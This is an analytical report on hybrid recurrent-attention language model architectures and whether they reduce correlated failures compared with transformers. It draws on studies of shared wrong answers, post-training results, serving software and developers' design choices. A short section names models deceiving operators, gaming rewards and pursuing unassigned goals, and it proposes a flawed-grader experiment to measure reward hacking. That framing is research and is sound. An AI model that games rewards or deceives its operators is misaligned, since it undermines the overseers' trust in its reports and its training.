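Li and Merrill, who both helped build Olmo Hybrid, report average gaps for groups of tokens, but not how often both models give a very low probability to the same correct token. They already have each model's loss on every token, so they could calculate this without further training.

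### Tracking changes, and how a hybrid's layers depend on each other

The clearest theoretical difference concerns tasks in which the order of many small changes matters. Suppose a program gives five variables different values and then swaps the values of pairs of them many times, and the task is to find the final value of one variable. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this in a single pass for programs of every length. It can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do.

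A recurrent layer can follow the swaps if its update can exchange two stored values. Olmo Hybrid makes this possible by doubling the part of gated DeltaNet's update that erases old content:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Suppose a table holds (3, 8) and the key is (1, −1)/√2. If α and β are both 1 and the layer adds no new value, the table becomes (8, 3). Without the factor of 2, it becomes (5.5, 5.5), and the table no longer shows which value was which.

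Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs of this kind. As the number of changes grew, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly, while the recurrent and hybrid models stayed close to perfect. The transformer and the hybrid were almost perfect at looking up one bit in a list. The recurrent model got 83% right when the list had 64 bits and 68% when it had 128, compared with 50% for guessing.

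The hybrids people use may lack this strength. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear leave out the doubling, and without it the small hybrid's accuracy after 128 updates fell to 36%. The doubling barely changed how well larger models predicted ordinary text, so it probably doesn't explain why Olmo Hybrid learns faster.

Another task combines the two skills. Five variables each hold a position in a list of bits, a program swaps their values, and the model has to give the bit at the position one of them now holds. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this at any length, while a recurrent model can't, and neither can a transformer if the same conjecture holds. In one solution, the recurrent layers work out the final position, which helps form the query that an attention layer uses to look up the bit.

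This makes the hybrid more capable, but neither kind of layer corrects the other's errors. If the recurrent layers get the position wrong, attention will look up the wrong bit. Suppose the recurrent step fails on 5% of cases and the lookup independently fails on 2%. Ignoring lucky guesses, the hybrid then fails on 6.9% of cases. If two independent systems with those same failure rates each gave a full answer, both would fail on only 0.1% of cases.

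The proof shows what a hybrid can do, but a trained model may divide the work differently. Even so, in any hybrid with recurrent layers before an attention layer, the attention layer computes its queries from vectors that the recurrent layers have already changed, so a funder can't treat a hybrid as two independent systems. Hybrids also keep some weaknesses of recurrent memory. Later text can crowd out earlier information in the recurrent state, and the attention layers may not make up for the loss.

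### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, tested on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from picking wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which had 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

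The researchers then estimated what makes two models agree. With a₁ and a₂ as the models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above the average, their result for the Hugging Face models is roughly

agreement = 0.398 + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂

plus 0.076 if the two share an architecture label and 0.066 if they come from the same company. Two models of average accuracy from different companies should therefore agree on 47% of their shared errors if they have the same label, and on 40% if they don't. For two models that are each two standard deviations above average, the formula gives 54% even with different labels and companies. High accuracy can thus raise agreement by more than a shared label does, which is awkward for a hedge that needs capable models.

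But we can learn almost nothing about alternatives to the transformer from the labels. They are the names of the software classes that load each model, such as "LlamaForCausalLM" and "Qwen2ForCausalLM", and both of these designs are transformers with very similar layers. Among the first 133 models in the paper's appendix, only one, Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct, isn't a transformer.

Many models with the same label also share their starting weights. Dozens of those 133 are modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The labels also don't reliably identify a model's family, since a model called free-evo-qwen72b is labeled Llama. Much of the 0.076 may reflect shared weights and training rather than shared layers. A funder can't use it to estimate how much a purely recurrent model would reduce shared errors.

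HELM includes three Jamba models, but Kim and colleagues had no architecture labels for that leaderboard. Their code and data are public, so anyone could check whether the Jamba models share fewer wrong answers with transformers of similar accuracy than those transformers share with one another. Three related models from one company are a small sample, but the check would not require training any new models.

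The study also found that using one model's answers to mark another's overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because wrong answers that both models gave were marked as correct. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company.

### How much agreement to expect

Like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, models may fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model fails on 30% of the questions overall, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to fail on 9%. But even if the models fail independently on each question, both fail on 0.25% of the easy questions and 30.25% of the hard ones, which averages 15.3%.

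Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, build this into the baseline. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both studies.) They assume that

P(model j gets question i right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They applied this to answers from the same two leaderboards. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

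However, they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the group shared a weakness, the questions that exposed it just looked hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed to agree no more than expected. The excess agreement among them appeared as they added models from other companies.

The same problem would affect a study of architecture. If nearly all the models in a sample use attention, a question that attention handles badly will look hard for models in general. To detect this, researchers need capable models without attention in the sample, and the lack of such models is part of the reason for wanting a hedge. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent, so choosing a baseline always involves judgement.

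The raw rate at which a model and its backup both fail matters to a funder whatever the cause, because the backup doesn't help on questions it also gets wrong. The funder also needs the baseline to decide what to fund, since a new architecture can only remove failures caused by the old one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula for the effective number, the three would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake. The study also doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training data or post-training, so it is weak evidence that the transformer causes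 the correlation.

### Deception, reward gaming and goals

Many funders concerned about safety care most about whether a model deceives its operators, games its rewards or pursues goals that nobody gave it. The studies here provide little evidence on any of these. They measure features, word predictions and test answers, and the largest matched pair has only 7 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't considered what switching to a hybrid means for safety, and suggest it as future work.

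Their post-training results do offer a hint. They put Olmo Hybrid through part of Olmo 3's post-training, ending with preference optimisation on identical data. These are the scores before and after that last step:

| Test | Olmo 3, before | Olmo 3, after | Hybrid, before | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 57.3 |
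| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 25.6 | 56.3 |

Training on the same preferences improved Olmo 3 more at mathematics and reasoning, and the hybrid more at chat. If the architecture caused this difference, models post-trained with the same method might not learn the same habits to the same degree. But Nvidia's experimental hybrid and transformer were almost identical after the same types of post-training.

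Software may explain part of the difference between the Olmo models. The hybrid's scores fell sharply under some software settings, apparently because of rounding errors like those in Nvidia's Super. An earlier stage of the hybrid's post-training also included extra examples of tool use. The result is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of a lasting difference in behaviour.

A more direct test would train both Olmo models with reinforcement learning on tasks with a flawed grader, and count how often each model exploits the flaw and on which tasks. Merrill and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of the computing time needed. For 1,684 training steps with texts of about 4,000 tokens, generating the practice answers would take about 2,700 processor-hours for Olmo 3 and about 1,300 for the hybrid at the settings that keep it numerically stable. With 32,000 tokens, the figures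 rise to 73,800 and 58,900.

To attribute a difference to architecture, researchers would have to repeat each run with several random seeds. Wang and colleagues found that retraining a transformer with a different seed changed its features, and that switching to Mamba added a smaller change on top of that. A difference between one hybrid and one transformer could therefore easily come from the seed.

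## What the cases share and where they differ

The table pairs each model with a transformer or rival and compares the two on each element that could cause both to fail. "Changed" means the two models differ on that element, "shared" means they have all or much of it in common, and "undisclosed" means the developers haven't published enough to tell.

| Models compared | Sequence layer | Data | Starting weights | Teachers | Post-training | Software | Developer |
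|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba and Mixtral | Changed | Changed | Changed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Changed | Changed |
| Nemotron-H and Nemotron-T | Changed | Shared | Changed | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Changed | Shared | Changed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Shared | Shared |
| MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-M2 | Changed | Changed | Changed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Changed | Shared |
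| Kimi Linear and Kimi K2 | Changed | Shared | Changed | Undisclosed | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 | Shared | Changed | Changed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Shared | Changed |
| RWKV conversion of Qwen2.5-72B and the original | Changed | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Changed | Changed |
| RWKV-7 and Qwen3-14B | Changed | Undisclosed | Changed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Changed | Changed |

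In Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, the developers changed the sequence layers and started from new weights but, as far as is known, kept nearly everything else the same. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 are almost the reverse, since they share a recurrent layer but have different developers and data. No pair is known to have had different teachers, though outsiders can't check this for six of the eight.

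"Changed" also somewhat overstates the difference, because the hybrids keep attention in roughly an eighth to a quarter of their sequence layers, and web text datasets overlap even when they are collected separately.

### Layers that fit the same slot

Like Mamba-2, the newer recurrent layers can replace attention layers without changes to the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues describe Kimi Linear as a drop-in replacement for full attention.

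Researchers at Nvidia used this property to compare three recurrent layers in the same model. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, start from a limitation of gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. In both, a single number, βₜ, controls how much of the old value the layer erases and how much of the new one it writes. Their layer separates the two:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ + (wₜ ⊙ vₜ − Sₜ₋₁Dₜ(bₜ ⊙ kₜ))kₜᵀ

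Dₜ holds a decay rate for each channel, bₜ sets how strongly the layer erases in each channel, and wₜ sets how strongly it writes each entry of the value. Suppose the table returns 2 for a key, the new value is 5 and there is no decay. With a single βₜ, the updated table returns a number between 2 and 5 for that key. With separate gates, the layer can also erase without writing, which gives 0, or write without erasing, which gives 7. If every entry of both gates equals βₜ, the formula is the same as in Kimi Delta Attention.

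To compare recurrent layers, the researchers trained hybrids in the style of Nemotron 3 Nano, with 31.6 billion parameters (3.2 billion active), on 300 billion tokens. They changed the recurrent layer and kept the attention layers, recurrent state size and training recipe fixed. They also slightly adjusted the width of the token-by-token networks to keep the parameter count equal.

| Recurrent layer | MMLU (average of two versions) | Code | Mathematics | Common sense | Overall |
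|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 66.3 | 75.4 | 60.1 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 48.7 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 62.7 |

Nvidia was testing its own layer, and the lead may not last in longer training, since 300 billion tokens is only about 1% of what Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on. But the experiment shows that a developer can adopt a new layer without changing much of the existing system.

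A Mamba layer has more parameters than an attention layer, so replacing attention with Mamba makes a model larger unless the developer shrinks something else. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, a study from Meta, calculate that in a model with a billion parameters, a Mamba layer has about 25 million and an attention layer about 10 million. They also combined both mechanisms in a single layer, with some heads using attention and others Mamba, and found that this gave the best trade-off between quality and speed.

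### Open research, common software and long prompts

Developers can find new layers in their competitors' papers. Gated DeltaNet-2 extends Moonshot's layer, which extended one that Nvidia researchers had helped invent. In April 2026, researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan published another refinement of both earlier layers (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *FG2-GDN*).

Serving software was a harder obstacle. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) describes how the program vLLM first ran hybrids with a fragile workaround. Users had to guess how many requests it would process at once, and guessing too high could exhaust the processor's memory. The developers then rebuilt vLLM so that KV caches and Mamba states share a pool of memory.

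All the pieces of this pool have to be the same size. In Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2, a block of cache for 16 tokens takes 64 KiB, while a Mamba state takes about 2.57 MiB. The developers made the cache blocks larger to match:

2.57 MiB ÷ 64 KiB ≈ 41.1, which rounds up to 42 × 16 = 672 tokens per block

Writing a Mamba state to one block of memory could corrupt another block, because the two kinds of layer arranged their data differently in the same memory. Changing the arrangement fixed the fault. Software that serves both kinds of layer can therefore fail in ways that wouldn't occur with either kind alone.

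By November 2025, vLLM supported hybrids from Alibaba, Nvidia, MiniMax, Moonshot and IBM. SGLang later supported Kimi K3 from its release day, also with a single memory pool. A small team can now serve an unusual hybrid without writing all of the serving code itself, but a bug in either program could affect models from many companies.

Large developers also had a growing reason to reduce the computation needed for long texts. PyTorch attributes long prompts to three practices: adding retrieved documents, having a model reason step by step, and running agents that add the output of each tool to the prompt. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens at every step, full attention needs about ten times as many comparisons for each new token at step 100 as at step 10. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work per token at both steps.

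### How merging changes which layers win

Once developers use a layer mainly in hybrids, they judge it by how well it works beside attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* tested whether the layers that work best on their own also work best in hybrids. It compared six recurrent layers, both alone and with recurrent-to-attention ratios from 3:1 to 24:1, across 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion.

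Among the smaller models, gated DeltaNet was the best layer on its own, averaging 44.2% on six short tests, and none of its hybrids did better. A hybrid with HGRN2, which has no delta rule, reached 45.6% at a ratio of 6:1, compared with 44.4% for a transformer. HGRN2 uses one gate for both forgetting and writing, so a channel that keeps 90% of its old content adds the new value with a weight of 0.1. These are small differences between small models, but AI21 similarly found that the original Mamba worked better with attention than Mamba-2 did.

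Hatamizadeh and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest one explanation. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested how often each could retrieve one of several similar facts from a text of about 1,000 tokens. On its own, Mamba-2 succeeded 29.0% of the time and Gated DeltaNet-2 72.6%. Adding sliding-window attention raised the scores to 82.0% and 93.0%, which narrowed the gap from about 44 points to 11. The attention window covered 2,048 tokens, more than the whole text, so attention could do much of the retrieval.

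Recurrent designs often rank similarly on their own and in hybrids with attention. Gated DeltaNet-2 had the highest average on general language tests in both settings. But the simpler of two Mamba-3 versions ranked last of six on its own and third in the hybrids. A developer who tests only hybrids has less reason to look for a recurrent memory that works well without attention, although a memory meant as a backup for a flaw in attention would need to.

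### Hardware, and who profits

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The phrase fits part of Mamba's history well, since Dao and Gu redesigned the layer as Mamba-2 to make better use of graphics processors. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, August 2026) still listed the lack of suitable software and hardware among the main drawbacks of linear attention.

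Hardware doesn't explain why developers kept some attention, because a fixed-size state can't reproduce arbitrarily long text on any processor. The software obstacle has also shrunk since Nvidia and others began paying to remove it.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could hold back other designs, and gives text diffusion as an example. That example is debatable, because diffusion models process many positions at once, which suits current processors. The warning applies better to designs that can't replace just one part of a transformer, because they can't reuse the rest of the network and gain little from developers' work on hybrids.

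Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, asks why innovators often earn little while customers and imitators benefit. He argues that when an idea is easy to copy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell the product. For language models, these include processors, training data, serving systems and customers. AI21 published Jamba's recipe and weights but had far fewer of these assets than its competitors. Nvidia can profit from hybrids no matter who designs them, because it sells the processors they run on.

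*Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* adds two parts to the framework: how well an innovator can protect its returns, and whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. The transformer is such a design, and the recurrent layer has become a component of it. Subquadratic's decision to keep its selection method secret makes sense within this framework because secrecy is one of its few protections.

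The framework fits Moonshot less well. Moonshot already had the complementary assets when it developed Kimi Delta Attention, and it published the layer anyway, presumably because it expected to make its money elsewhere. Teece's theory is also about whether inventors profit, not whether they stay independent. An inventor that sells its company to an incumbent for a good price has profited, but the funder has still lost a separate developer.

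### Developers that kept to attention

Some large recent models have no recurrent layers. Marin, an open project to train language models, finished pretraining one with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) on 5 November 2026. Three-quarters of its 48 layers use sliding-window attention over 2,048 tokens, and the rest use full attention. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives three main considerations behind the design:

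- **Hardware efficiency.** The team had 768 Nvidia processors from mid-July and wanted the best possible model by December. What mattered most was the share of the processors' theoretical speed that the training run could actually use.
- **Proven stability.** Two earlier Marin models had finished within 1% of their predicted loss without any sudden jumps. A very different architecture would have given up that evidence, so it needed a larger advantage to be worth using.
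- **Closeness to published work.** The team wanted lessons from other groups' reinforcement learning to carry over to its own first large runs.

These are reasons to avoid any big change, and they would apply even if a recurrent layer were slightly better. Marin also had an easy alternative in sliding-window layers, which store a fixed number of tokens. At long lengths, that design saves about as much memory as a 3:1 recurrent hybrid. In matched tests by MiniMax and Alibaba, though, the recurrent hybrids scored higher than the sliding-window ones.

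Marin did adopt short convolutions, which recurrent layers often include. These mix each token with the few before it, and Marin uses them at several points in its network. A developer can therefore borrow part of an alternative to the transformer without using its memory mechanism.

DeepSeek has also stayed with attention in its V4 models. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses two new types of attention. One merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and reads only a selection of the merged entries. The other merges many more tokens at a time but reads all the merged entries.

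With a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's V3.2 and 10% as much KV cache. Replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones reduces the cache to about 25% of its original size. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's figures also include savings from lower numerical precision. DeepSeek probably decided against recurrent layers because it could get the savings it wanted without them. It took the same approach in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), where the first two of 40 layers use sliding windows and the other 38 use compressed sparse attention.

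### What the closed developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 language models with known designs by September 2026. It includes no Claude or Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-2 and the two open-weight GPT-OSS models. Claims that the industry has moved to hybrids therefore apply only to developers that publish their designs, and these don't include the makers of the strongest models. Those models may or may not contain recurrent layers.

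In 2024, Google published Griffin, an architecture with two recurrent layers for every layer of attention over nearby tokens. It also released RecurrentGemma, a family of open models based on Griffin, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

*Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) describes Oryx, which can switch between attention and a recurrent layer partway through a text. Each Oryx layer updates both a KV cache and a recurrent state at every token, using the same keys and values, so either mechanism can take over at any point. In training, the researchers divided texts into chunks, for example of 128 tokens, and randomly assigned each chunk to one mechanism. At 1.4 billion parameters, Oryx was about as good as a transformer at retrieving information while using attention for less than 10% of the tokens. This saves computation but not memory, because Oryx has to keep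 the cache in case it uses attention later.

Griffin and Oryx are evidence that Google is interested in such layers, not that Gemini uses them. Google's open Gemma 3 models mix full and sliding-window attention, but that provides little evidence about Gemini's design either.

### The case that merging erases the hedge

On this view, a separate alternative stops being useful as insurance once incumbents adopt its best idea. Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot all changed the sequence layers but kept most of the pipeline, so any flaw in the pipeline also affects their hybrids. Merging also weakens the case for building anything separate. Investors can get most of the efficiency from an incumbent's hybrid, and researchers who want incumbents to use their layers will improve them to work alongside attention. AI21's experience suggests that an inventor may not survive long enough to offer a separate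 alternative.

The main objection is that merging erased little, because none of the separate alternatives has matched the best transformers and so none could have replaced them in an emergency. AI21 stopped developing Jamba because selling models wasn't profitable, and it might have stopped even if nobody had copied the design. Merging has also made a future hedge easier to build, because the layers now have fast code, public weights and serving software that a new developer can use.

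### The case that differences between hybrids preserve part of it

A few years ago, nearly all leading models used full attention. Leading models with published designs now use Mamba-2, gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention or no recurrent layer at all, along with several kinds of sparse and compressed attention. A flaw in the delta rule would not affect Nemotron 3 or DeepSeek V4, which don't use it. The choice of recurrent layer may also affect how a model searches its text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids, the recurrent layers build the query that softmax attention uses. Two hybrids with the same attention layers but different recurrent layers could therefore search for different information and miss different facts.

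But these designs are closely related. Gated DeltaNet is a special case of Kimi Delta Attention, which is a special case of Gated DeltaNet-2. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid all have about three recurrent layers for each attention layer. All the leading hybrids still retrieve text with softmax attention, so a flaw in it could affect them all. Nobody has published a count of how often hybrids from different companies give the same wrong answers, so it is unknown how much their differences still protect against shared failures.

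### The case that the sequence layer never supplied much independence

Models get their facts from data and many of their habits from post-training, so two models with different sequence layers can share both. Oryx supports this view, since its two mechanisms can evidently work with nearly the same learned content. At least 90% of its weights are the same in both modes, yet at 1.4 billion parameters each mode scored at least 0.7 points higher than a matched model that had only that mechanism.

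Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ran a cruder experiment. They limited each attention layer in ordinary transformers to the first four tokens of the text and the 60 most recent, without retraining the models. Llama-3.1-70B's average on six short tests fell only from 79.1 to 78.2, so long-range attention contributes little to those scores.

The same restriction sharply lowered scores on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on school mathematics fell from 75.6 to 0.0, and it reached only 41.7 with a window of 512 tokens. A change to the sequence layer can therefore greatly affect long reasoning while hardly affecting short tests. Oryx shows that attention and recurrence can share what they learn when researchers train them together, but models trained separately may differ more.

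The disagreement is really about where failures come from. Suppose a leading transformer and its backup each fail on 10% of cases. Flaws in attention and flaws in training together cause 7 of those 10 percentage points in the transformer, and any failures that don't come from a shared cause are independent. The table shows how often both would fail, for two invented divisions of the 7 points:

| Backup | Attention causes 1%, training 6% | Attention causes 6%, training 1% |
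|---|---|---|
| Transformer, same training | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| No attention, same training | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Transformer, separate training | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| No attention, separate training | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A second transformer with its own data and teachers is a much better backup than a recurrent model from the same pipeline if most failures come from training, but the recurrent model is better if most come from attention. A hybrid with the same training could do as badly as the first row if the flaw lies in the attention it keeps. Training probably causes more of the known failures, but a funder who pays for a backup is also worried about undiscovered flaws, which could lie in attention.
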